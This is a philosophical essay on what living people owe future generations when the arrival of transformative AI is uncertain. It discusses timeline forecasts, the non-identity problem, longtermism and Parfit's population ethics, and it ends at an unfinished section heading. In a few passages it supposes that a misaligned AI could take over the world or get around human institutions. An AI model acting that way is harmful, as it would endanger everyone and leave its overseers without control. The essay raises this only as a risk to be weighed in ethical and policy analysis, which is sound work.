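# Obligations to future generations when the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain

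## The question and the ideas it needs

Intergenerational ethics is the study of what people living at one time owe to people living at another. Philosophers have touched on it since antiquity, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, John Rawls in 1971 was the first to give obligations to future people a systematic place in a theory of justice. Writers since then have mostly used examples of slow change, such as saving, oil reserves and the climate, and have mostly assumed that the world of 2100 will grow out of today's by ordinary steps.

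Artificial intelligence makes that assumption hard to keep. AI able to transform civilisation may arrive within a few years, after several decades, or never. If it arrives soon and goes well, a forest planted now for the year 2100 may matter little to people alive then. If it goes badly, there may be no people in 2100. If it never arrives, the forest matters as much as before. The question is what living people owe future people while nobody knows which of these will happen. "Future people" means people not yet conceived, whose existence may depend on what others do now, so it excludes children who are already alive.

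### Owing something to someone

Someone who promises to help Stephanie move house and then fails to turn up has done wrong, and has wronged Stephanie in particular. Jonker (2017), in *In Defense of Directed Duties*, uses this case to introduce the directed duty, which one person owes to another. According to *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, the practical difference lies in what follows a breach: Stephanie is the right person to receive an apology and redress, and she has the power to forgive. With a reason to make the world better, there is no such person. A rich man who buys a boat instead of paying for a public garden may have passed up a chance to do good, but no particular person can demand an apology.

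"We ought to leave a habitable planet" can therefore mean three things. It can mean that the people of 2150 will have a complaint against us if we don't. It can mean that a world of flooded cities is a worse world, which gives us a reason to prevent it whether or not anyone has a complaint. Less obviously, it can mean that we have a duty to somebody else, and that future people benefit when we fulfil it. A man who promises a dying friend to look after her orchard feeds strangers for decades, but he owes the work to his friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an obligation of this kind, in which living people owe it to past and present people not to wilfully destroy the goods their predecessors left or the conditions for their contemporaries' long-term projects.

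Some philosophers deny that future people can have rights, because someone who does not exist cannot have anything. The standard reply is that future people have no rights now but will have them once they exist, and that acts done now can frustrate the interests those rights will protect. For example, someone who buries a bomb with a hundred-year fuse under a school is still to blame, even though the pupils have not been born yet.

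How far the reply applies depends on what a right is. On the will theory, a right gives its holder control over another person's duty, to enforce it or waive it. People in 2150 can't exercise control over people today, so on this theory they hold no rights against us. On the interest theory, a right protects an interest, even if its holder can't demand anything. The will theory has trouble accounting for infants' rights for the same reason it has trouble with those of future people, which is some reason to prefer the interest theory. But even the interest theory gives nobody a right to be brought into existence. It protects those who will exist, and so leaves open whether anyone is wronged if future people never exist.

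### Why future people are unlike distant strangers

People in the distant future are out of sight, like people on another continent, but they also have no power over anyone alive today. Most people accept that they may not poison the river of a farmer on another continent, and that farmer can refuse to trade, sue, protest, or tell a journalist. A person born in 2200 can do none of this to anyone alive today. She also has no vote, and she cannot return a favour or bargain over the terms on which she inherits the world. This imbalance is permanent, whereas power between contemporaries shifts. Some philosophers answer the point about favours with indirect reciprocity, in which each generation repays its parents by giving to its children. Others propose trustees or public offices to speak for the unborn.

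The deeper difference is that living people affect whether future people exist, how many there are, and who they are, whereas no shopper's decision today can mean that the distant farmer never existed. People affect who will exist all the time, mostly by accident. The European Commission estimated in 2014 that the Erasmus programme, which pays for students to study abroad, may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would not have existed if their parents had stayed at home.

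Ignorance about the future also matters, but it does not always grow with distance. It is safer to predict that a given policy will have changed, or a given resource run out, by 2200 than by 2030. But nobody can know which individuals will be alive in 2200.

If transformative AI arrives in ten or twenty years, many of the future people it affects first will be children at the time, and they will share the world with today's adults for decades. They will be able to complain to us directly, and to look after us or refuse to. The lack of reciprocity is therefore a weaker reason to ignore them than to ignore people in 2200, though their existence still depends on us.

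### Worse for someone, or simply worse

Because choices affect who exists, philosophers disagree about how to compare outcomes. On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. An impersonal view compares outcomes by how well lives go, regardless of who lives them. Suppose one policy leads to a generation whose members each have a well-being of 50, and another leads to an equally large generation of entirely different people, each with a well-being of 80, where any score above zero is a life worth living. The second policy is better on an impersonal view. On a strict person-affecting view it is hard to say why, since the people at 50 would not have existed under the second policy. This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous.

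The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out a weaker person-affecting view, on which a person can complain if she falls below a level that everyone ought to reach, whatever would otherwise have happened to her. If that level is 60, the people at 50 can complain, even though their only alternative was never to exist. If it is 40, they cannot, and the gap between 50 and 80 does not affect what they are owed.

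The impersonal view, combined with the size of the possible future, supports longtermism. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define its moderate form as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the view that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend this view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, where "far" means roughly a century or more after the decision.

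Ten billion lives per century for a million years makes 100 trillion lives. A trillion lives per century for 100 million years makes a million trillion. Even if the larger future has only a 1% chance, it amounts to 10,000 trillion lives in expectation (the number of lives multiplied by the probability), a hundred times the total in the smaller one. The expected size of the future therefore depends on the biggest scenario one takes at all seriously. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument may depend on how one treats very small probabilities.

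Even if Greaves and MacAskill are right about which outcomes are better, it does not follow that anyone is obliged to bring them about. Philosophers call claims about which outcomes are better axiological, and claims about what people ought to do deontic. Most people think that bringing about the best outcome is sometimes forbidden, because it would violate someone's rights, and sometimes optional, because it would require too great a sacrifice. To get from the axiological claim to the deontic one, Greaves and MacAskill argue that when enough value is at stake, such rights and sacrifices matter little by comparison.

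In *Staking Our Future*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen rejects that bridge using a case from T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, suffering painful shocks, and rescuing him would mean interrupting a World Cup match. Many people judge that he should be rescued however many viewers lose their enjoyment. Yet if small pleasures add up, leaving him there would be the better outcome if enough people were watching. A defender of the bridge can reply that small pleasures never add up to that much, so rescuing Jones is better. Mogensen answers with a chain of cases. Relieving a slightly milder pain in far more people is better than relieving Jones's, and relieving a still milder pain in even more people is better again. After enough such steps, sparing the viewers their disappointment is better than rescuing Jones.

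The case shows that a large total benefit cannot by itself settle what one ought to do. How it applies to human survival is less clear, because future people stand to gain whole lives rather than small pleasures. The two situations are more alike if each possible person gains only a tiny increase in the chance of having that life.

### Transformative AI and existential risk

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 to mean AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would be.

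The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) offers a marker that is easier to recognise. Ord calls AI transformative when it changes civilisation, for instance when it could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if its aims conflicted with ours), or when it has doubled the rate of technological progress. "Arrival" means the time at which AI reaches that point. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a poorer marker. Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside, which is plainly visible from the valley, but walkers inside it cannot agree on when they entered. For obligations to future people, when AI changes the world matters more than when it qualifies as AGI.

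*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to drastically and permanently destroy its potential for desirable development. Besides extinction, this includes cases where humanity stagnates permanently, reaches technological maturity in an irreparably flawed form, or reaches it in good condition but later ruins its prospects.

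The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" matters for AI because it does not tie the definition to our species. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) adds sentience (the capacity for experience) and argues that successors that are both intelligent and sentient, including machines, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She also notes that philosophers dispute whether human extinction would be bad at all. Those who doubt that it would be bad can still count a permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

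Decision theorists call a choice a decision under risk when the outcome is unknown but the odds are known, as in roulette. Under deep uncertainty, the evidence does not strongly support any single probability distribution. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies the term more widely, to cases where experts do not know or cannot agree on how the system works, on the probabilities, or on how to value the outcomes. The arrival of transformative AI arguably fits all of these descriptions. Ord's 80% interval for it runs from 3 years to 100.

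### Three routes from AI to future people

The arrival date of transformative AI changes who will be born. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that if conception were delayed by a split second, a different sperm cell would very probably fertilize the egg, and a different child would be born. A technology that reshapes work will change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. If it arrives ten years earlier, the population a few generations later will probably include almost none of the people who would otherwise have existed.

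The outcome of the transition affects whether future people are born and how rich or free they are. Extinction would leave no later generations. A successful transition might make later generations very wealthy. *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"* describes a move from an economy in which human intelligence is the bottleneck to one in which intelligence is abundant and easy to copy. But wealthy generations might not be free. Greaves's list of possibilities includes an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world.

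The arrival of transformative AI can also undo what earlier generations did, or make it permanent. Ord expects it to disrupt plans that mature afterwards. A fund that parents build up over forty years to pay for their grandchildren's education may be pointless if education and work have changed beyond recognition by then. Laws and institutions could instead become permanent. If those in power at arrival can use AI to entrench their position, a constitution or a distribution of property that would once have lasted a few generations might last indefinitely. These effects would make slow investments less valuable than they look, and the state of the world's institutions at arrival far more important. People living at the time could not be sure which effect had occurred, since a regime that looks permanent may still fall.

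### Hurry and Wait

A simple example brings these routes together. Suppose that a group of governments controls the pace of AI development and must choose between two policies:

| Policy | Arrival of transformative AI | Chance of human extinction at arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Hurry | in 10 years | 10% |
| Wait | in 20 years | 5% |

The figures are illustrative, not forecasts. For simplicity, the example also assumes that extinction, if it happens, happens at the moment transformative AI arrives, that nothing else threatens humanity before then, and that a surviving world does equally well afterward under either policy.

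Wait halves the risk, raising the chance of survival from 90% to 95%. It also delays whatever good AI would bring by ten years, and some people alive today will die in those years of diseases that AI might have cured. But if humanity does not survive, it lasts ten years longer under Wait than under Hurry. Nearly everyone conceived after the governments choose will exist only because of that choice, so a woman born thirty years from now under Hurry could not truthfully say that Wait would have been better for her.

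The choice in the example is also easier than a real one, because the dates and probabilities are known exactly. Governments would have no agreed figures for either, and would not know whether ten more years would reduce the danger at all.

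## How uncertain the arrival date is

Real governments have forecasts instead of the fixed dates in Hurry and Wait. A good forecast is a distribution that spreads probability over many years and leaves some for the possibility that transformative AI never arrives. Forecasters usually report the median, which is the date with an equal chance of arrival before and after it, and an 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one.

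### What forecasters expect

In 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers, asking when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Ord reports in an essay for Forethought that the expected wait shortened by about 30% between the two surveys, and that the combined 80% intervals ranged from years to centuries. Those surveys are now out of date. Before ChatGPT came out, people who expected AGI "soon" meant in ten or twenty years, but by early 2026 many who expected it late were giving the same figure.

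Forecasts moved again in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had sent four researchers to the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the researchers concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, as measured by well-specified tests, and that most of the speed-up came from AI models. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They moved their forecasts to earlier dates and cited METR's report as the biggest single reason.

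The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) gives AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, because in both a machine can try many ideas and check which ones work.

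Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced. In a conversation with Kokotajlo published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil traces the disagreement to the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep making AI research more efficient on a fixed stock of hardware, with each improvement speeding up the next, until ten years of progress fit into perhaps six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too thin to justify much confidence.

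| Forecaster and date | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, for Forethought, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reported in March 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
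| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI | likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel, 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | by 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
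| Erdil, in conversation with Patel, 27 November 2026 | an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | 10–20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in conversation with Patel, 27 November 2026 | full automation | median 2040 |

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The table omits this date because it is a company's target with no probability attached.

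The condition in the third row, "if nobody deliberately slows down", matters for any government that could slow AI development. An unconditional forecast already includes a guess about what governments will do, so a government that treats the forecast as fixed when making its decision is relying partly on a guess about what it will decide.

Ord's threshold matters most for future people. On Ord's figures, a forest planted to mature in 2100 has at least a one in ten chance of doing so in a world that AI has not transformed.

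### Reading a lopsided distribution

Nearly all of these distributions climb quickly to a peak within a few years and then tail off over decades. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution from March 2026, for example, into American presidential terms: a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later.

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028. Yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, so a quiet 2028 would not have shown that he was wrong. The median is 2030. The mean, which averages all the years weighted by their probabilities, is later again, and it depends heavily on the tail. Suppose that arrivals in the first three terms come on average in 2028, 2031 and 2035. If the later ones come on average in 2050, the mean is

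0.28 × 2028 + 0.35 × 2031 + 0.13 × 2035 + 0.24 × 2050 ≈ 2035.

If the later arrival dates average 2100, the mean rises to 2047, while the median stays the same. If there is any chance that transformative AI never arrives, the mean is infinite.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI appears in 2027, and many readers took the year as a firm prediction. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

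The chance that transformative AI has not arrived by a given year is more useful to someone planning for future generations. In Kokotajlo's distribution, that chance is 72% in January 2029, 37% in January 2033 and 24% in January 2037.

Suppose transformative AI has not arrived by January 2029. The 28% for the current term drops out, and the remaining 72% is scaled up to 100%. The chance of arrival in the next term becomes 35/72, or 49%. The chance is 13/72, or 18%, for the term after that and 24/72, or 33%, for any later date. The median is then around January 2033, four years away, about as far off as it was in March 2026. If AI doesn't arrive in that term either, the new median will be later than January 2037, so the median wait will have grown.

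With a long-tailed distribution, each year without transformative AI is evidence that building it is harder than it looked, whereas a train that is ten minutes late is usually close. The hazard rate (the chance of arrival in a period, given that AI has not arrived before it) falls from 49% for the term beginning in 2029 to 35% (13/37) for the one beginning in 2033.

This calculation uses only the fact that transformative AI has not arrived, but in practice people would know much more. If 2029 passed without it, evidence that AI systems were doing most AI research would suggest that it was close, while stalled progress would suggest that it was further off. Forecast arrival dates could move earlier during 2026 because METR's evidence outweighed the months that passed without arrival.

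### A date for the technology or a date for its effects

Most of the table is about what AI will be able to do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine when it transforms society. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, and somebody has to redesign them before patients benefit. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects the large effects over decades, not months or years.

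On this view, the arrival date depends on when AI becomes capable enough and how long it then takes to change the world, both of which are uncertain. Even if we knew that AI would match the best human experts in 2030, a lag that could last from 10 to 40 years would put arrival anywhere between 2040 and 2070.

The lag is more plausible for benefits than for dangers. Hospitals and courts have to adopt AI before it can improve them, but an AI that could seize power would not need their permission. Narayanan argues that bottlenecks delay the bad effects of AI capabilities as well as the good ones. That is plausible for mass unemployment, which depends on employers changing how they work, but less so for takeover, where the worry is that the AI gets around the institutions in its way. If bottlenecks delay the benefits but not the danger, several generations could live with the risk before anyone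 enjoys most of the gains.

Kapoor and colleagues also question the evidence for early capability. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Patel would reply that AI companies need recipes that train better models, not elegant papers, and can find out whether a recipe works by trying it. So a good part of the dispute about dates is about how much of AI research is searching for answers that can be checked and how much is deciding what to look for.

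### Whether the numbers are good enough to use

One complaint is that forecasters are predicting something vague. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research (2025)* notes that researchers dispute both parts of the concept, intelligence and generality. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in a May 2025 essay, listed in their *At a glance*, and deny that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Vagueness also makes forecasts hard to score. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research had to write its own definition of "powerful AI" before it could give Anthropic's prediction a probability, which it put at about 6%.

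Ord's comparison to a cloud on a mountainside partly answers this, since people can plan a route through a cloud even if its edge is blurred. But it does not make different people's forecasts comparable. Ord's 2038 and Erdil's 2040 are answers to different questions, so their closeness does not show that the two forecasters nearly agree. The best remedy is to define the threshold by the decision being made. People planning a pension fund, for example, need to know when AI might make the fund pointless, whatever that AI is called.

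The size of the revisions is more troubling. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence. METR then published a report that, by the group's reading, showed AI was already making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even under the group's most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

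Correct reasoning can still produce a large revision. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in a model that gives some observation a 4% chance, and 10% confident in a rival that gives it a 50% chance. If the observation occurs, the first model scores 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 and the rival scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the rival is now more probable, at 0.05/0.086, or 58%. The November revision is therefore not a sign of confusion, but it does suggest that the extra confidence in August was premature and that the November numbers may change too.

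They also rest on evidence that outsiders cannot check. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report, saying competitors could use it. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports another objection, that the growth in Anthropic's capabilities seems to come from spending on computing power, and that this spending is growing even faster. If that is right, the speed-up is weaker evidence that AI is improving itself, and it could fade when the spending slows.

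People who have studied the question also disagree with one another. Ord treats this as a reason for everyone to hold a broad distribution, because a forecaster with a narrow one must think that equally informed rivals are very unlikely to see things more clearly. The obvious way to broaden a forecast is to average it with the others. Suppose Kokotajlo gives 55% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 (he has said only that it is above 50%) and Erdil gives 20%. Equal weights produce 37.5%. Giving Erdil three times as much weight produces 29%, and giving Kokotajlo three times as much produces 46%. There is no agreed way to set the weights, so averaging doesn't remove all of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing in 2024 about estimates of existential risk from AI, called such figures pseudo-quantification and thought them too unreliable to guide policy. Anyone who takes the same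 view of arrival-date estimates will want a decision rule that needs no probabilities.

Forecasts of AI progress do have a modest track record, however. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of actual progress. The general public and the forecasters with the best records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. So the forecasts carried some information, though most were too low. It is unclear how far this record applies to forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) and still expect a late arrival because she thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it, as Epoch AI points out in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Interest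 rates may offer a check from outside the field, though interpreting them depends on how people discount the future.

Refusing to use any numbers has drawbacks too. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because experts also find it credible that it won't. Waiting for better evidence does not help the mayor much, and Ord expects the uncertainty about AI to last until the events happen.

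A rough forecast is often enough to make a decision. Imagine a sea wall that will be useful from 2050 if transformative AI has not arrived by then, and worthless if it has. If the wall would return ten times its cost, it is worth building as long as the chance of non-arrival by 2050 is above 10%. The chance is higher than that in both Ord's distribution and Kokotajlo's from March. If the wall would return only twice its cost, the chance has to be above 50%, and it is lower than that in both distributions. The two forecasts have medians eight years apart but lead to the same decision in both cases. It would matter which forecast was right only for some returns between two and ten times the wall's cost.

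## Can people be wronged by a choice that brought them into existence?

A sea wall that will be useful from 2050 mostly benefits people who have not been conceived yet. Philosophers disagree about whether those people could blame today's government if it decides not to build the wall and the sea floods their streets. Their complaint seems obviously justified, but it faces the non-identity problem again, because many of them would never have existed if the government had built the wall. A large public project changes where people live and work, and so which children they have.

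### How the problem arises

Everyone alive came close to never existing. Gregory Kavka named this the precariousness of existence in 1982, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) thinks that three centuries after a community chose between two social policies, nobody in it would also have been born under the other policy. Few of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways or cars.

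In Parfit's Depletion case, a community can either conserve its resources (Conservation) or run them down (Depletion). Under Depletion, life is slightly better than under Conservation for three centuries, then much worse for many centuries, though still worth living. A woman born four centuries after the community chose Depletion would never have existed under Conservation. Since her life is worth living, it is hard to see how Depletion was worse for her. The same is true of everyone else in her time, and the people of the first three centuries gain.

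The strict person-affecting view, which Parfit puts as "what is bad must be bad for someone", implies that Depletion has no bad effects. Most people who consider the case find this incredible, so they must either reject the view or show that Depletion is bad for someone.

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) distinguishes the claim that an outcome can't be worse if it is worse for no one from the claim that an act can't be wrong if it is worse for no one. A philosopher can reject the claim about outcomes and keep the one about acts.

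### What it means for Hurry and Wait

Within months, the choice between Hurry (arrival in 10 years, 10% extinction risk) and Wait (20 years, 5%) would start to change who is born. It would affect investment, jobs and news, and through them people's daily lives. If humanity survived, roughly half of the people alive after about forty years, and nearly everyone alive after a century, would owe their existence to the governments' choice.

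If disaster strikes at arrival, however, most of its victims will be people alive today. At about 130 million births a year, children conceived after the choice will make up roughly one in seven of the people alive in ten years, and a little over a quarter of those alive in twenty. Everyone else can object to Hurry in the ordinary way, since they would have existed under either policy and Hurry doubled their risk of dying when AI arrived. Some of them might also gain from earlier AI, so Hurry need not be worse for them overall. Only the children conceived after the choice are in the position of the people in Depletion, since a child who dies at eight because of Hurry would not have had those eight years under Wait.

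The non-identity problem does little to weaken the case against a risky AI project that could kill everyone within a decade or two, because most of the people it would kill already exist. Climate change is different, because many of its worst effects will fall on people not yet conceived. The problem matters much more to claims about the world that later generations inherit.

The original example leaves this out by assuming that a surviving world does equally well under either policy. Suppose instead that a hurried transition leaves bad institutions in place, so that everyone born afterwards has a well-being of 50, while Wait would have led to an equally large population of different people with a well-being of 80. Then the people at 50 are in the same position as the people in Depletion.

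A disaster can also come long after the choice that caused it. In Parfit's Risky Policy, a community buries nuclear waste to live slightly better for a century. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about the age of 40. Their lives were worth living, and under a safer policy they would never have existed. A hurried transition would have the same structure if it made society dependent on AI systems with a flaw that people discovered only several generations later.

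### Accepting that nobody does wrong

The philosopher David Boonin accepts that such choices are not wrong. On his view, governments that choose Hurry do no wrong to later generations, even if those generations live at 50 when others could have lived at 80. Boonin does not deny that the outcome is worse. As Parfit explains, Boonin compares such choices to keeping a small sum of money instead of giving it to an aid agency that would save a distant child's life. Most people think it would be better to give the money, but they do not think it wrong to keep it.

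Boonin also tries to explain why his conclusion seems implausible. In ordinary life, people who are badly off because of what someone did are usually worse off than they would have been otherwise. Boonin thinks we carry this assumption over to unusual cases where it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that philosophers have clearly distinguished being badly off from being worse off since Parfit's book, and still think Depletion is wrong. Boonin himself is troubled by the Risky Policy, where his view allows a community to kill tens of thousands of people for a slightly higher standard of living.

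Parfit's main reply is that an act is wrong if it makes things go much worse and the agent could have done something else that was worse for nobody, violated no rights and had no other moral flaw. Suppose a couple could have a healthy child instead of a sick one by waiting two months, and waiting would burden nobody. If they don't wait, they can't excuse themselves by saying that waiting would have been a sacrifice, as someone who keeps her money can say about giving it away.

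Parfit's reply is convincing when the better choice requires no sacrifice. But under Wait, living people whom earlier AI might have cured would die. His reply therefore does not show that Hurry is wrong, and Boonin's position is easier to defend here than in the couple's case.

### Comparing lives, whoever lives them

A more common response is an impersonal view, on which a population at a welfare level of 50 is worse than an equally large one at 80, whoever the people are.

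Parfit thinks a bad effect matters just as much when it is worse for no one, and he illustrates this with two medical programmes. One would treat pregnant women for a condition that would otherwise disable the children they are carrying. The other would find women with a temporary condition that would disable any child they conceived now, and advise them to wait two months. Each programme would mean that 1,000 children a year were born healthy instead of disabled, but there is money for only one. Cancelling the treatment would be worse for the children it would have protected, while cancelling the advice would be worse for no one, because the disabled children would not have existed if their mothers had waited. Parfit still thinks the programmes are equally worthwhile. If that is right, the low well-being of later generations counts against Hurry just as much as if the same people would have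 lived under both policies.

Populations of different sizes are harder to compare. Suppose Hurry leads to 10 billion people, each with a well-being of 50, and Wait leads to 6 billion, each with a well-being of 80. Total well-being is 500 billion under Hurry and 480 billion under Wait, so Hurry is better on a view that counts only the total. This view also leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, which is that for any population with excellent lives, some vastly larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

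A view that counts only the average avoids this and favours Wait, but it also has absurd results. If everyone is in torment, adding people in slightly milder torment counts as an improvement because it raises the average. Another view subtracts a fixed amount, say 20, from the value of each life before adding them up, which gives 300 billion for Hurry and 360 billion for Wait. But a life at 10, which is worth living, then counts as a loss, and enough such lives can count as worse than a smaller number of miserable ones.

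Parfit returned to the problem in an unfinished paper that he submitted the day before he died in 2017. He now thought it could be good for someone to come into existence with a life worth living, even though it would not have been worse for her never to exist. Such a person receives an "existential benefit". On this view, Hurry is not worse for the people at 50, but it benefits them less than Wait would have benefited other people.

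Under Parfit's Wide Dual Principle, these benefits can make an outcome better in two ways, by being greater in total or by being greater for each person. In the example with unequal numbers, Hurry provides 4% more benefit in total, while Wait provides 60% more to each person. The large gain for each person plausibly outweighs the small gain in total, in which case Wait is better.

Parfit hoped that the principle would also avoid the repugnant conclusion. He compared a million people who each receive 1,000 units of benefit with 100 billion people who each receive 1. The larger population has 100 times the total benefit, but each member receives only a thousandth as much, so Parfit judged it worse. Masny (2019), in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, argues that even the best version of the principle cannot avoid the repugnant conclusion. The difficulty appears if the larger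 population grows to 10 trillion. Each person in the smaller population still receives 1,000 times as much, but the larger one now has 10,000 times the total, and that ratio can rise without limit. Parfit ends his paper by suggesting a further belief, that no increase in the total can make up for a great loss of quality.

These difficulties call for caution with arguments about astronomically large populations, but they give little reason to doubt that 10 billion people at 80 would be better than 10 billion at 50.

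Many people prefer a compromise on which bad effects count for less if they are worse for no one. Parfit objects that this leads in a circle. Imagine three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lives to 60 | lives to 80 | never exists |
| B | lives to 80 | never exists | lives to 60 |
| C | never exists | lives to 60 | lives to 80 |

Suppose a loss counts for more if it falls on someone who exists in both outcomes being compared. Then outcome A is worse than B because Tom is worse off in A, B is worse than C because Harry is worse off in B, and C is worse than A because Dick is worse off in C. Parfit concludes that the three outcomes are equally good.

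Parfit allows that people may sometimes be right to favour those who already exist, just as parents may save their own child instead of several strangers. So governments might be justified in choosing a policy that is better for living people but worse overall. But he warns that if each generation did this, together they might wreck the Earth.

### Complaints from people who are no worse off

Impersonal comparisons can show that Hurry is worse without showing that it wrongs anyone. Some philosophers argue that it does wrong people, because we can wrong or harm people without making them worse off.

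The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several arguments that an act can wrong or harm someone without leaving them worse off overall. An airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race wrongs him, even if the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. Seana Shiffrin argues that a gold bar dropped from the sky as a gift harms you if it hits you on the head, even though you end up richer. Elizabeth Harman holds that causing someone pain, disease or early death harms her, whether or not she is worse off overall.

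Kavka's slave child example is a strong case for this approach. A couple agree, for $50,000, to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child suffers but has a life worth living, and would never have existed without the contract. If everyone has a right not to be a slave, the couple violate that right. Similarly, if a hurried transition produced a rich but permanent tyranny, its subjects could complain of their lack of freedom.

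Finding a right that covers people who are free and well off is much harder. In one version of Depletion, later generations are better off than we are, but much worse off than the different people who would have lived under Conservation. Parfit thinks no plausible theory gives them a right to an even higher quality of life. If transformative AI makes even the survivors of a hurried transition much richer than we are, they will be in the same position. Later generations might then have rights against oppression and misery, but no right to the best future that was available.

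Parfit also doubts that people would insist on such rights. When a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man wrote angrily to *The Times*. He said that his mother had been 14 when he was born and that his early years had been hard, but that his life was well worth living. Parfit thinks such a man could waive his right to a good start in life. The philosopher David Velleman replies that a person can be glad to exist without waiving that right.

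The argument from rights also seems to condemn too much. If an enslaved couple have a child who is bound to be a slave, the child's right is violated, yet the parents do not seem to act wrongly. One answer is that the enslaved couple, unlike the couple in Kavka's case, do not exploit their child for gain. On this view, a generation that gave up its descendants' freedom to get AI's benefits early would be like Kavka's couple.

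In his most powerful objection, Parfit compares two women. Any child Sarah has will have a disease that kills at 40. Clare's child will have it too if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Most people think Sarah may have a child but Clare ought to wait. Yet if Clare goes ahead, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. So Clare's act must be wrong because she could have had the healthier child instead.

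The same reasoning applies to the people at 50. If no slower path had been possible, few would say that bringing them into existence wronged them. Hurry treats them the same way whether or not Wait is available. This is a good reason to think that the objection to their low well-being is impersonal, but it does not undermine the objection to slavery and tyranny.

### Two ways to keep the complaint personal

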